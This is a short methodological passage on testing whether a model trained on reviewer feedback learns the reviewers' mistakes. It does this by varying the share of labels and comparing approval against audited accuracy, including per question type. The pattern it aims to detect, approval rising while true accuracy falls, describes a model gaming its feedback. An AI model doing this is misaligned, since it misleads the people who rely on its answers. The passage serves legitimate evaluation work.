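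The most direct test is to vary the amount of feedback. A developer can train the same model on random samples of 10%, 30% and 100% of the available labels, several times each, and score every resulting model on the same audited answers. About 1,000 audited answers per model are enough to detect a difference of 4 or 5 percentage points in most cases. The developer should then plot approval next to true accuracy. If approval keeps rising with the number of labels while accuracy falls, the model is learning the reviewers' mistakes. Plotting each kind of question separately also helps, because an overall gain can hide a loss on the questions that reviewers judge badly.
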